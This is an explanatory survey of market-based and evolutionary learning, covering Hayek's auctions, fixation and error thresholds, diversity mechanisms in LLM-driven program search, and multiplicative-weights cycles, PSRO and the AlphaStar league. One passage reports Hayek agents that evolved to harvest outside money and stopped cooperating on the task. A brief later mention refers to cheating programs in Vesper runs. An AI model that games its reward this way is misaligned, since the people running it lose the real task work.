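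The design follows three principles: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and trades between agents conserve money. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself.

An agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and usually receives a tenth of the copy's later profits, plus a small fixed sum. Agents also pay a small tax on computation. The system removes an agent only if its wealth falls below its starting capital, and returns the remaining wealth to the agent's creator. A new agent can therefore be removed after a loss on its first purchase, while an established agent can draw on past profits.

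A run on Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a blocked car, shows how the payments work. The profits below leave out taxes and payments to creators.

| Agent | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| a1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| a1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| a1198 | 13.741 | 13.000 (reward) | −0.741 |

The last agent won two auctions in a row, so its second payment went to itself. It bid slightly too much and lost money, though it was profitable on other puzzles. Every payment between the first bid and the reward cancels out, so the four profits add up to 6.251, the reward minus the first bid. The agents as a group can gain only by earning more reward from the world.

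### What Hayek solved

The main test was Blocks World. The program had to copy a stack of colored blocks using only three other stacks, one of them for the copy, and declare when it had finished. It received a reward only after a correct declaration. Training began with one block and moved on to taller stacks as the program improved.

The best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. Over 1,000 agents had evolved into recognizable types: "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added correct ones, and "closers" declared the job done. Most bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the stacker that made the most progress usually won.

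Those runs used a hand-written function that counts the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek learned an approximate count and solved stacks of about 50 blocks. Another version discovered the exact count, but it ran so slowly that it had reached only 20 blocks after a week.

The best competing learning method that Baum and Durdanovic tried was a neural network that learned to evaluate positions. It reached 8 blocks with the counting function and 4 without it, in an easier version of the task where the program did not have to recognize that it had finished. Hayek's advantage over these methods therefore did not come only from the counting function. Search-based planning programs had solved stacking problems with 80 to 100 blocks, but those problems were simpler and the programs were told the goal.

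Hayek solved about 10 of the 20 movable pieces of a randomly scrambled Rubik's cube. In Rush Hour, it solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles across all runs, but never more than nine in a single run. Genetic programming, a method that breeds whole programs, solved none of the full puzzles with the same instructions.

Progress on the cube stopped when the next useful sequence of moves became too long for mutation to find. Payments can reward a useful agent once it exists, but they can't make one much easier to discover.

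### Breaking the rules of the economy

In one set of runs, Baum and Durdanovic changed the auction so that the winner was chosen with probability proportional to the bid, as in ZCS. In these runs, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

Choosing an auction's winner at random, with probability proportional to each bid, breaks property rights because an owner can't be sure of keeping what it values. Suppose an owner bids 13 to keep a nearly solved problem and 100 other agents bid 1 each. The chance that one of the low bidders wins is 100/113, or 88%. The owner then receives 1 for something worth 13, so agents that make progress tend to lose money.

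When money could enter from outside, for example because new agents arrived with free capital, the agents evolved to collect that money and stopped cooperating on the task. Bugs in the code caused the same behavior more than once. This is an early example of selection favoring an exploit. When the computation tax took too much of the agents' money, the population collapsed into essentially random agents.

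These runs changed one part of a working system, so they are good evidence that Hayek depends on its rules. They don't show that every system of this kind needs the same rules. XCS, for example, deals with strong overgeneral rules without property rights, by changing how fitness is defined.

### Promises backed by wealth

Hayek is supported by an economic argument and experiments, but there is no proof that it will perform well on a given task. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) prove guarantees for a simpler auction that treats each decision separately. In every round, each strategy, called a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. It bids the promised reward or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.

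With w as a hypothesis's wealth, a as its allowance for the round, r as the reward and b as the winning bid, the updates are

- for the winner: w′ = w + a + r − b
- for every other hypothesis: w′ = w + a

Suppose one hypothesis has a wealth of 2, always promises 0.9 and always delivers 0.5. A rival with enough wealth promises 0.6 and delivers it. Leaving out allowances, the first hypothesis wins three times and loses 0.4 each time. It can then bid only its remaining 0.8, and after that win it has 0.5 left. From then on, the rival outbids it, because over-promising has used up the wealth it needed to back its bids.

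The allowance lets the agent keep testing the first hypothesis. If the hypothesis receives 1/n in round n, it has to save another 0.1 before it can outbid the rival again. This takes about 105 rounds near round 1,000 and about 1,050 near round 10,000. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, the agent tests the hypothesis about 69 times and loses 0.1 each time, or 6.9 in total.

Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit over time, but the average amount paid per round to all hypotheses combined must approach zero. The table compares three possible allowances for hypothesis i in round n.

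| Allowance | Total for one hypothesis | Average paid out per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n²·i²) | limited | approaches 0 | a good hypothesis may never get another test |
| 1/i² | unlimited | stays at 1.64 | hypotheses can overbid forever |
| 1/(n·i²) | unlimited | approaches 0 | both conditions hold |

The total must be unlimited because a limited one could leave a hypothesis that was unlucky early on unable to afford another test. Suppose the total is unlimited and a hypothesis never wins after some round, even though it keeps promising more than the winning bid. Its wealth can then only grow, and it eventually reaches 1, the largest possible promise. Wealth no longer limits its bid, so it wins the next time it promises more than the others bid, which contradicts the assumption that it never wins.

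The condition on the average comes from adding up the accounts. Wealth never falls below zero, so the total of the winning bids can exceed the total reward by at most the allowances paid so far. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), these total about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds and 23.7 after a million, so the agent's average overestimate is at most 0.0123 and 0.000024 per round, respectively.

Together, the conditions give a guarantee about actual rewards. Suppose that in each decision one option always gives a reward of at least a certain amount, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of those amounts. The guarantee does not limit how long this takes. A hypothesis far down the list also gets a very small allowance, which is much like a low initial weight.

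This differs from a regret bound, which counts the rewards that untried options would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second would give 1 whenever the agent chooses the first, but gives 0 whenever the agent chooses the second. An agent that always takes the first option has a regret of 0.5 per round, although switching would earn it nothing. In the auction, a hypothesis that promises 1 for the second option receives 0 at every test and runs out of wealth. The agent takes the first option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

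### Wealth as weight

In some markets, wealth works exactly like a weight. Suppose each trader bets all its wealth on the possible outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities. If trader i holds a share wᵢ of all wealth and gave probability pᵢ to what happened, its new share is

wᵢ′ = wᵢ·pᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ·pⱼ

This is Bayes' rule, the special case of Hedge described earlier. If two equally rich traders give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the market's probability is 0.6. After rain, the first trader holds two thirds of their combined wealth and the second holds one third.

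In Hayek and in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, the highest bidder makes the whole decision, and wealth only limits how much a bidder can bid. A rich hypothesis that promises little therefore has no influence, and doubling its wealth changes nothing if it can already afford to bid what it promises.

Logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that partly inspired this auction, handles budgets differently. Traders buy and sell claims about mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method runs a copy of each trader k at every positive whole-number budget b, and each copy can trade only while it cannot lose more than its budget. The method then multiplies that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b), which reduces its maximum loss to b·2^(−k−b). These maximum losses add up to 2 over all traders and budgets, so the traders together cannot lose more than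 2, however long the market runs.

The auction has no such limit, because the total of its allowances grows without bound. One reason for this design is that a hypothesis must buy a whole decision, whereas a market trade can be arbitrarily small. A hypothesis needs wealth close to 1 to back a promise close to 1, and a finite fund could not provide that much to each of infinitely many hypotheses.

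## How a population loses variety, and how variety is kept

Hayek stopped improving on Rubik's cube when mutation could no longer produce the next useful sequence of moves. A search can also stall when its population becomes too uniform to supply new material. Chance and selection both reduce variety, and copying with alterations restores it.

### Chance and the loss of new strategies

A better strategy usually starts as a single copy, which can easily vanish. Suppose every generation has N members, each of which gets a randomly chosen parent, with a slight bias toward the better strategy. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability that a type with a constant advantage eventually takes over completely, which geneticists call *fixation*. In a haploid population, where each member carries one copy of each gene, the formula is

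u = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here p is the type's starting share and s is its advantage, so s = 0.05 means 5% more offspring on average. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives this formula for haploids, which have one copy of each gene, and another for organisms with two. A type that starts with one member has p = 1/N, which makes the numerator about 2s. In a large population the denominator is close to 1, so the probability of a takeover is also about 2s. A strategy with a 5% advantage takes over 9.5% of the time and otherwise disappears.

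| Population size | 5% better | Equally good | 5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | effectively 0 |

In a population of ten, a slightly worse newcomer takes over nearly half as often as a slightly better one. In larger populations, bad newcomers very rarely take over, but good ones are almost as likely to die out as they are in small populations.

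Much of the loss happens in the first generation. A single copy of a strategy with a 5% advantage has a 35% chance of leaving no offspring in the next generation, according to a formula in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*. The risk of loss falls as the number of copies grows. With ten copies, the strategy eventually replaces the others 63% of the time, and with thirty copies, 95% of the time.

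A beneficial mutation is less likely to take over if a few members do most of the reproducing. In *The Effect of Post-Reproductive Lifespan on the Fixation Probability of Beneficial Mutations*, the chance of a takeover is proportional to the ratio of the population's *effective size* to its actual size. The effective size is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift, and uneven reproduction lowers it.

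An advantage also helps less if it varies from one generation to the next. Kimura found that small variations with variance V reduce a single copy's chance of taking over from 2s to about 2s − V, where s is the average advantage. In one of his examples with larger variations, V is ten times the average advantage, and a type that starts with 1% of a very large population takes over only about 3% of the time. A learning system could create such variations if it scores each generation on a new batch of test problems and different batches favor different strategies.

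Drift removes variety even among equally good strategies. *Structural Drift* explains that the expected share of each strategy stays constant, but its actual share varies at random until it reaches 0 or 1 and can no longer change. This happens faster in smaller populations. In a population of N, two members of a generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, so the chance that two random members have different strategies is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. That chance halves in about 17 generations when N is 25, and in about 693 when N is 1,000.

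### Premature convergence

Selection can remove variety much faster than drift does. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 uses approach A and half uses approach B. Every version of A currently outscores every version of B, but B has more room for improvement. Tournaments of two reduce B's expected copies from 500 to 250, then 62, then 4, then none. Tournaments of seven leave about 8 after one generation and none after two. B therefore survives only if a version good enough to compete with A appears within the first few generations.

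*Premature convergence* occurs when relatives of an early leader fill the population before the search reaches a better region. Combining two parents then adds little, because they are nearly the same. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same problem in program search, where the system keeps choosing parents close to an early high-scoring program.

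Selection is supposed to concentrate on what works, so loss of variety isn't always a fault. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, trained three copies of a small language model to free storage space in a simulated computer network. Each new version learned from records of its predecessors' successful attempts. All three lineages merged or abandoned many more strategies than they added. The table gives the average space gained per run in separate tests. The training rules differed from version 6 onward.

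| Training data | Version 1 | Version 9 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier datasets | 5.2 GB | 20.0 GB | 25.6 GB |
| Three most recent | 5.7 GB | 18.8 GB | 14.9 GB |
| Three best-scoring | 7.3 GB | 19.1 GB | 9.5 GB |

Dodgson and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations for the collapse in the last row, which looks like a result of selecting too hard on past scores. In one, training on peak performances wore away the basic skills that connected the strategies. In the other, the best datasets came from different periods and preserved too many incompatible strategies. With only one lineage per rule, it's impossible to tell which explanation is right or to rule out chance.

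### Too much variation

The opposite failure occurs when offspring differ from their parents so often that the population can't hold on to its best type. Manfred Eigen described this limit, the *error threshold*, in 1971. Let Q be the fraction of the best type's offspring that are exact copies, and let σ be its fitness divided by that of the rest. The best type persists only if

Q · σ > 1

A type that is 1.5 times as fit as the rest must copy itself correctly more than two thirds of the time to persist. If altered offspring never change back, its share of the population settles at (Qσ − 1)/(σ − 1), where Q is the fraction of copies that are correct and σ is the type's fitness relative to the rest. For σ = 1.5, that share is 70% when Q is 0.9, 10% when Q is 0.7, and zero when Q is two thirds.

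Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) stress in *Quasispecies Made Simple* that when a population crosses the error threshold, a less fit type that copies itself more reliably replaces the best one, which is not the same as extinction. They also show that if altered offspring can change back, the best type never quite disappears, so there is no strict threshold.

Longer instructions need more accurate copying. If each of ν symbols has the same probability q of being copied correctly, the whole instruction is copied correctly with probability Q = q^ν. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) gives an example with 20 symbols and a best type that reproduces five times as fast as the rest. By the paper's formula, q must exceed 92.3%. With 200 symbols, q would have to exceed 99.2%.

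When harmful mutations are frequent, a fit but fragile type can lose to a less fit but robust one. Bull and colleagues compare a type that has three offspring with a type that has two but suffers harmful mutations at half the rate. If the rates are 20% and 10%, the first type leaves 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 intact offspring and the second leaves 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the rates are 60% and 30%, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, so the second type wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because small changes do little harm to a type on a flat part of the fitness landscape. Tejero and colleagues argue that the error threshold is itself an example, because selection still operates there but favors robustness.

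*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) confirmed the prediction with computer programs that copy themselves. Forty ancestors each gave rise to two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the main type from the high-mutation population. When the two types in each of these pairs competed at increasing mutation rates, the slower type won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough.

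Robust types do not always win. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, the fragile types beat the robust ones in every pairing except one, where the mutation rate was very close to the fragile type's error threshold. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* similarly describes a critical mutation rate below which the fitter type keeps its lead.

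### Where the analogy with learning systems breaks

The arithmetic of drift applies to any system that draws parents at random from a small population. The error threshold applies where every copy is changed at random. Population-based training, for example, randomly alters the settings it copies. If a network depends on one precise learning rate, its copies may lose its advantage, while copies of a slightly worse network that tolerates a range of learning rates may keep their performance.

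A program database is different because the system edits a copy and keeps the original. Too much variation wastes trials on bad edits, but it can't erase the best program unless the system also deletes it. Drift therefore mainly affects which programs get offspring.

A language model's edits also differ from random mutations. According to *EvoMaestro*, the model reads a parent program, reasons about its algorithm and proposes a targeted change, or combines ideas from several parents. A complete rewrite can preserve everything useful in a program, whereas one random symbol change may break it. The mutation rate in Eigen's formula has no clear counterpart for such edits.

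The analogy was closer in the early systems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which introduced FunSearch, treats its model as a source of varied, grammatically valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. But in both old and new systems, one model may write most of the edits. If it tends to produce certain solutions, it can propose them for unrelated parents, and lines that started far apart may grow alike without copying from each other.

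### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing, which *TurboEvolve* traces to work by Goldberg in 1987, reduces the score of a strategy when many others are similar to it. In the simplest version, the system divides each strategy's score by the number of strategies within a fixed distance of it, including the strategy itself.

Suppose a population of 90 contains one approach that scores 1.0 and another that scores 0.5. Ordinary selection would eventually leave only the first. With sharing, each approach's score is divided among its members, so the population settles at 60 and 30. At that point 1.0/60 equals 0.5/30, and neither approach can gain by growing.

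The drawback of this protection is that a third of the trials keep going to an approach that is half as good. Like fitness-proportional selection, sharing depends on the zero point of the score, so adding 10 to both scores would shift the balance to 46 and 44. The system must compare up to 4,005 pairs in a population of 90, and the designer has to decide how close two approaches must be to count as similar. If the distance is too large, different approaches have to share a score, and if it is too small, every trivial edit counts as a new approach.

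Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, avoid measuring distance in one of their rules for choosing parents. The chance of choosing a program is proportional to

(performance factor) × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

The performance factor lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 for a program with the median score. A strong program with a factor of 0.9 and eight offspring gets a selection weight of 0.1, while a median program with no offspring gets 0.5, making it five times as likely to be the next parent. This helps keep an early leader from crowding out programs that have rarely been chosen, but it also uses trials on mediocre programs only because they haven't been edited yet.

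ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is on circle packing, a common test problem in which 26 circles must fit into a unit square without overlapping. The score is the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result with 150 samples, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. But it also rejected near-duplicate programs and learned which language models gave the best edits, so we can't tell from this result alone how much the parent rule contributed.

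### Islands

An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately, with occasional copying between them. An early leader can then take over its own island while other approaches continue elsewhere. FunSearch runs its islands as follows:

1. Every island starts with a copy of the same user-supplied program.
2. For each prompt, the system picks an island at random, shows the language model two programs from it, and asks for a new one.
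3. The new program goes into the same island.
4. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest.
5. Each emptied island restarts with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor.

The resets move effort from stalled searches to promising ones, but they also remove variety. If there are ten islands, at most five of the original lines survive the first reset. An approach that needs five hours to become competitive is removed by the reset at four hours. Keeping the islands separate also has a drawback, because each of the ten gets only a tenth of the trials.

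Islands also don't remove the need for repeated runs. One of FunSearch's hardest problems was to find a large *cap set*, a collection of points in a grid with no three on a line. Only four of 140 runs found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. At that rate, a researcher would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success.

Designers disagree about which programs should move between islands. *CodeEvolve* (2025) periodically exchanges the best ones. *ShinkaEvolve* doesn't let an island's best program leave, which keeps the islands distinct but slows the spread of the most successful code. *RankEvolve* sends the top fraction of an island's programs to neighboring islands but doesn't let a program migrate twice. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a language-model agent runs each island throughout the search, is shown the best programs from neighboring islands, and decides whether to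 use them.

Frequent migration can undo the separation between islands. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands in a ring, each with at most five programs, and copied the top programs to adjacent islands every 50 completed programs. An outstanding program could therefore reach every island after two migrations, or 100 programs. Their runs typically produced several hundred programs, so most of the search came after one lineage could have spread to every island.

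Separate islands also give little protection if they all start with the same program, as in the table-reordering task from *Let the Barbarians In*.

### Archives that keep the best of each kind

MAP-Elites sorts strategies into a grid by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. In *RankEvolve*, each island has its own grid. One axis is the length of a program's code, and the other is how much its text differs from the rest of the population. A new program enters if its cell is empty or if it scores strictly higher than the program already there.

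A long program can therefore survive as long as no program in its own cell beats it, even if every short program does. Later edits can then improve it. *RankEvolve* describes this as crucial, because a search that always edited the best program would soon stagnate.

The designer has to choose the axes, and bad axes protect the wrong kind of variety. Two versions of one idea can occupy separate cells because one is longer, while two unrelated algorithms of similar length compete for the same cell. The number of cells also grows quickly with each added axis. With ten divisions per axis, two axes give 100 cells and three give 1,000, and many of the occupants may be poor parents.

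A system can do well on circle packing without a grid. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, AlphaEvolve combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid, while their own system, Vesper, uses only islands. Vesper's best score was 2.63599 and AlphaEvolve's was 2.6358. The systems used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid.

ShinkaEvolve tries to reject duplicates before testing them. It converts each new program's code into a list of numbers and compares that list with those of the other programs on its island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The check saves the most time when tests are slow. But similar code can behave very differently, so the model may reject a small change that would have fixed an important error.

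### Selection on single test cases

An average score hides which tests a strategy passes. *Lexicase selection* instead puts the test cases in a random order for each choice of parent. It keeps only the strategies with the best result on the first case, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one remains or the cases run out. Consider three programs and four cases:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
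|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

R has a poor average but is the only program to solve case 4 fully. Lexicase selection picks R when case 4 comes first, which happens a quarter of the time, and picks P otherwise. Offspring might then combine R's solution to case 4 with P's strength on the other cases.

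However, the rule never picks Q, which has the best average, because Q isn't the best on any single case. With a tolerance that also keeps programs within 0.15 of the best result, Q survives any of the first three cases alongside P and then beats P on case 4. Q now wins three quarters of the time, R still wins a quarter, and P never wins.

GEPA, a method for improving the written prompts of language-model systems, uses a related rule. It keeps every candidate that is best on at least one training example as a possible parent, and favors those that are best on more examples. In the table, it would pick P three times as often as R and never pick Q. The number of candidates kept can grow with the number of examples, and if the scores are noisy, one lucky result can keep a weak candidate. Both rules need a separate result for every case, so a system can't save effort by testing each candidate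 on only a few cases.

FunSearch uses test-case results less strictly. It groups programs that have the same score on every test input, picks a group with a preference for high average scores, and then picks a program from it with a preference for short code. Suppose 500 programs have identical scores on every input, and one other program has the same average but different individual scores. The lone program is as likely to be picked for a prompt as the other 500 combined. FunSearch also strengthens its preference for high-scoring groups as an island fills, and relaxes it at regular intervals.

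### How much the variety mechanisms contribute

Removing one part of a system at a time is a better test of each part's value than a record score. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports such tests on circle packing and a signal-processing task. The full system gives more trials to promising islands and adjusts how much each island explores. When progress stalls, it also creates new islands and writes new guidance for the language model.

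Removing the written guidance caused the worst results on both tasks. Choosing islands adaptively helped more with signal processing, while adjusting exploration within islands helped more with circle packing. A version that visited the islands in turn still scored 2.618 on circle packing. Creating islands when needed appeared to work better than having a fixed number of two or five. These tests compare different ways of running islands, so they don't measure the benefit of having islands.

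Ishibashi and colleagues found a larger effect from changing how the language model makes its edits. They compared Vesper with OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, using the same island settings, language model and budget of 40 million tokens (short pieces of text). OpenEvolve gets each edit from a single request to the model, while Vesper's agents run their programs and fix errors before submitting the programs.

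| System | Programs produced | Tokens per program | Best score in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.541 |
| Vesper | 452 | 89,600 | 2.636 |

Vesper did better with fewer than a third as many programs. Vesper's tokens cost more, so Ishibashi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, using a cheaper model, with enough tokens to match Vesper's spending. That run produced 4,239 programs but stalled at 2.502. The systems differ in several ways, and two runs are few, but the results suggest that better edits can matter more than additional generations.

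Vesper can also let its agents read the records of every island's past trials. With the stronger model and a check for cheating programs, the best score was 2.631 with this access and 2.636 without it. With this model, the runs with access produced more programs, 568 on average compared with 338, which doesn't fit Ishibashi and colleagues' suggestion that reading the records used up tokens that could have gone to more programs. The difference in scores is small and could easily be chance, since there were only two runs per condition, though shared records might have made the islands more alike.

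## When strategies are scored against each other

In a game, a negotiation or a market, a strategy's score depends on which opponents it meets, so the population becomes part of the evaluator. A strategy can gain weight because the opponents it beats have become common, and it can lose weight after improving if its rivals improved more. There may be no best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another.

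### Rock, paper, scissors by hand

Suppose a population plays this game against itself. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each strategy's score is its average result against the current population. Rock's score is then the weight of scissors minus the weight of paper, and the other two scores follow the same pattern. The table shows Hedge with a learning rate of 1.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
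|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.511 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.616 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.385 | 0.540 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.757 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 0.034 | 0.562 |
| 12 | 0.790 | 0.032 | 0.178 |

In the first round, rock scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper scores 0.3 and scissors scores −0.2. Paper therefore gains weight, and it keeps gaining for four rounds. Paper is the same strategy throughout, so the gains don't mean it is improving. Its weight rises because rock is common and falls once scissors has become common.

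After 12 rounds the lead has passed from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, which now has 0.79 of the weight, up from 0.5 at the start. Each low point is also lower than the one before. Rock falls to a low of 0.076 in round 6, paper to 0.026 in round 11, scissors to 0.007 in round 17, and rock again to 0.0017 in round 24.

### Why the weights spiral outward

This happens because the product of the three weights falls every round unless the weights start out equal. Each round, Hedge multiplies the product by exp(η × the sum of the three scores) and divides it by Z³, where Z is the total weight before rescaling. The three scores always sum to zero, so only the division changes the product. Z is the weighted average of exp(η × score). The weighted average score is zero, because every win is another player's loss, and the exponential curves upward, so Z is greater than 1 unless all three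 scores are equal, which happens only when all three weights are equal. In this case the product falls from 0.030 to 0.0044 over the 12 rounds. It eventually approaches zero, and at least one weight must then be close to zero too.

The replicator equation, the continuous-time version of the same rule, keeps the product constant. From the same start, the population would circle forever, with every weight staying between about 0.18 and 0.52. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a broad family of continuous-time learning rules behaves like this in zero-sum games, with almost every path returning arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

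The outward spiral is just as general. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, studies games with a *Nash equilibrium* (a set of mixes from which no player gains by switching alone) in which every strategy has positive weight. If all players use multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate of at most 1/4 and do not start at an equilibrium, then for any positive number, however small, eventually at least one weight is always below it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion by tracking the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors rises as the product of the weights falls. Their result also covers players with different or decreasing learning rates and several other learning rules. *Stochastic Multiplicative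 Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that the weights still approach the edge with probability 1 when players draw their moves at random from their weights.

A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not stop it. At a rate of 0.1, each lap near the center takes about 109 rounds and leaves the weights about 20% further from equality.

The common statement that multiplicative weights converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games is about the average of the weights over time, so these results don't contradict it. In the example, the averages over the 12 rounds are 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41, much closer to one third each than the final weights are. With a constant learning rate, the usual proof shows only that the average gets within a certain distance of equilibrium, which depends on the rate.

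### No weight threshold is safe

Cheung also shows that the near-extinctions are temporary. In a two-player zero-sum game whose only equilibrium uses every strategy, if the learning rate is small enough, at least two of the players' weights repeatedly fall below any given level and later recover. For rock-paper-scissors with a learning rate below 1/21, Cheung's formula guarantees that these weights keep returning to at least 1/21, or about 0.048.

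Any weight threshold for removal, however low, can therefore delete a strategy that would have recovered. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.01 removes scissors in round 16. Nothing then beats paper, so paper takes over, and the resulting population would lose every game to scissors. In such a game, a low weight shows only that a strategy does badly against its current opponents.

The fixed-share rule helps here by giving every strategy a minimum weight, which pulls the population toward equal weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, this pull is stronger than the spiral near the center if α, the fraction of weight shared out each round, exceeds about 0.0017. But if the game's equilibrium is not equal weights, the rule pulls toward the wrong point. Daskalakis and Panageas show in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that a variant called optimistic multiplicative weights makes the weights themselves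 converge. This variant damps the swings by counting the latest score twice and subtracting the one before.

### What Elo leaves out

Designers often summarize many matches in a single rating for each player. The best known is Elo, developed for chess, which predicts that a player rated d points above its opponent wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Elo, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If A beats B at those odds and B beats C at the same odds, their ratings imply that A beats C at 100 to 1. If C beats A, no set of ratings can fit all three results. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies get the same rating when they play each other equally often, so Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches that one side always wins. Ratings also depend on who else is playing, so paper's rating goes up if more rock players join.

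AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is a practical example. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing its training opponents in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
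|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favoring those that beat the agent | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half past versions that beat it | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play was rated only 21 Elo points below the mixture, which predicts a win rate of 53% for the mixture against self-play. But the self-play agent tended to lose to some earlier version of itself, which means it had forgotten how to handle an old strategy. Training only against past versions avoided this but made learning much slower.

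### Policy-space response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) keep old strategies and record how every pair does against each other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the method as a loop:

1. Start each player with one strategy, such as random play.
2. Play the strategies against each other and enter the average results in a table.
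3. Compute a mix of strategies for each player from the table, for example the Nash equilibrium.
4. Hold that mix fixed and use reinforcement learning to train a new strategy against it.
5. Add the new strategy to the table and repeat.

If rock is the only strategy at first, training produces paper. The equilibrium of the table with rock and paper is all paper, so training next produces scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is one third each. No strategy can beat that mix, so the search is finished. A system that trained against only the newest strategy would go from scissors back to rock and never finish. That method is a special case of PSRO in which all the weight goes to the newest strategy.

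PSRO takes a lot of computation because every loop requires a full training run and the table grows quickly. If two players have 20 strategies each, adding one to each side creates 41 new pairings. The Hoeffding inequality used for races gives about 740 games per pairing to estimate each win rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, so extending the table once takes about 30,000 games. With four players, a table of 20 strategies each has 160,000 entries.

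*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience needed to train new strategies, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to reduce the need for simulated games. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes the new strategies as programs that people can read.

The method still depends on the training step finding a winning reply if one exists. If reinforcement learning didn't find scissors, the table would contain only rock and paper, and always playing paper would look like the solution.

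### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar was trained in a league with three types of agent. *Main agents* are trained to beat every other player. They play partly against themselves and partly against past players, with more games against those that beat them most often. *Main exploiters* play only against the current main agents and are trained to find their weaknesses. *League exploiters* play against all past players and are trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The training process regularly adds frozen copies of all three types to the league and periodically resets the exploiters to an earlier agent that had learned only from human games.

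An exploiter can be useful even if most of the league could beat it. DeepMind (2019) compares it to a training partner who exposes a friend's flaws instead of trying to win against everyone. Many exploiters would look weak enough to remove if they were judged by average score.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each role contributed in smaller runs on one map with one pairing of game factions. A higher population score, in the last column, means the whole league is harder to exploit.

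| League | Elo of main agents | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

By Elo's formula, main agents from the full league would beat those trained without exploiters about 84% of the time. The population score changed more in relative terms, which suggests that exploiters improved robustness more than Elo can show.

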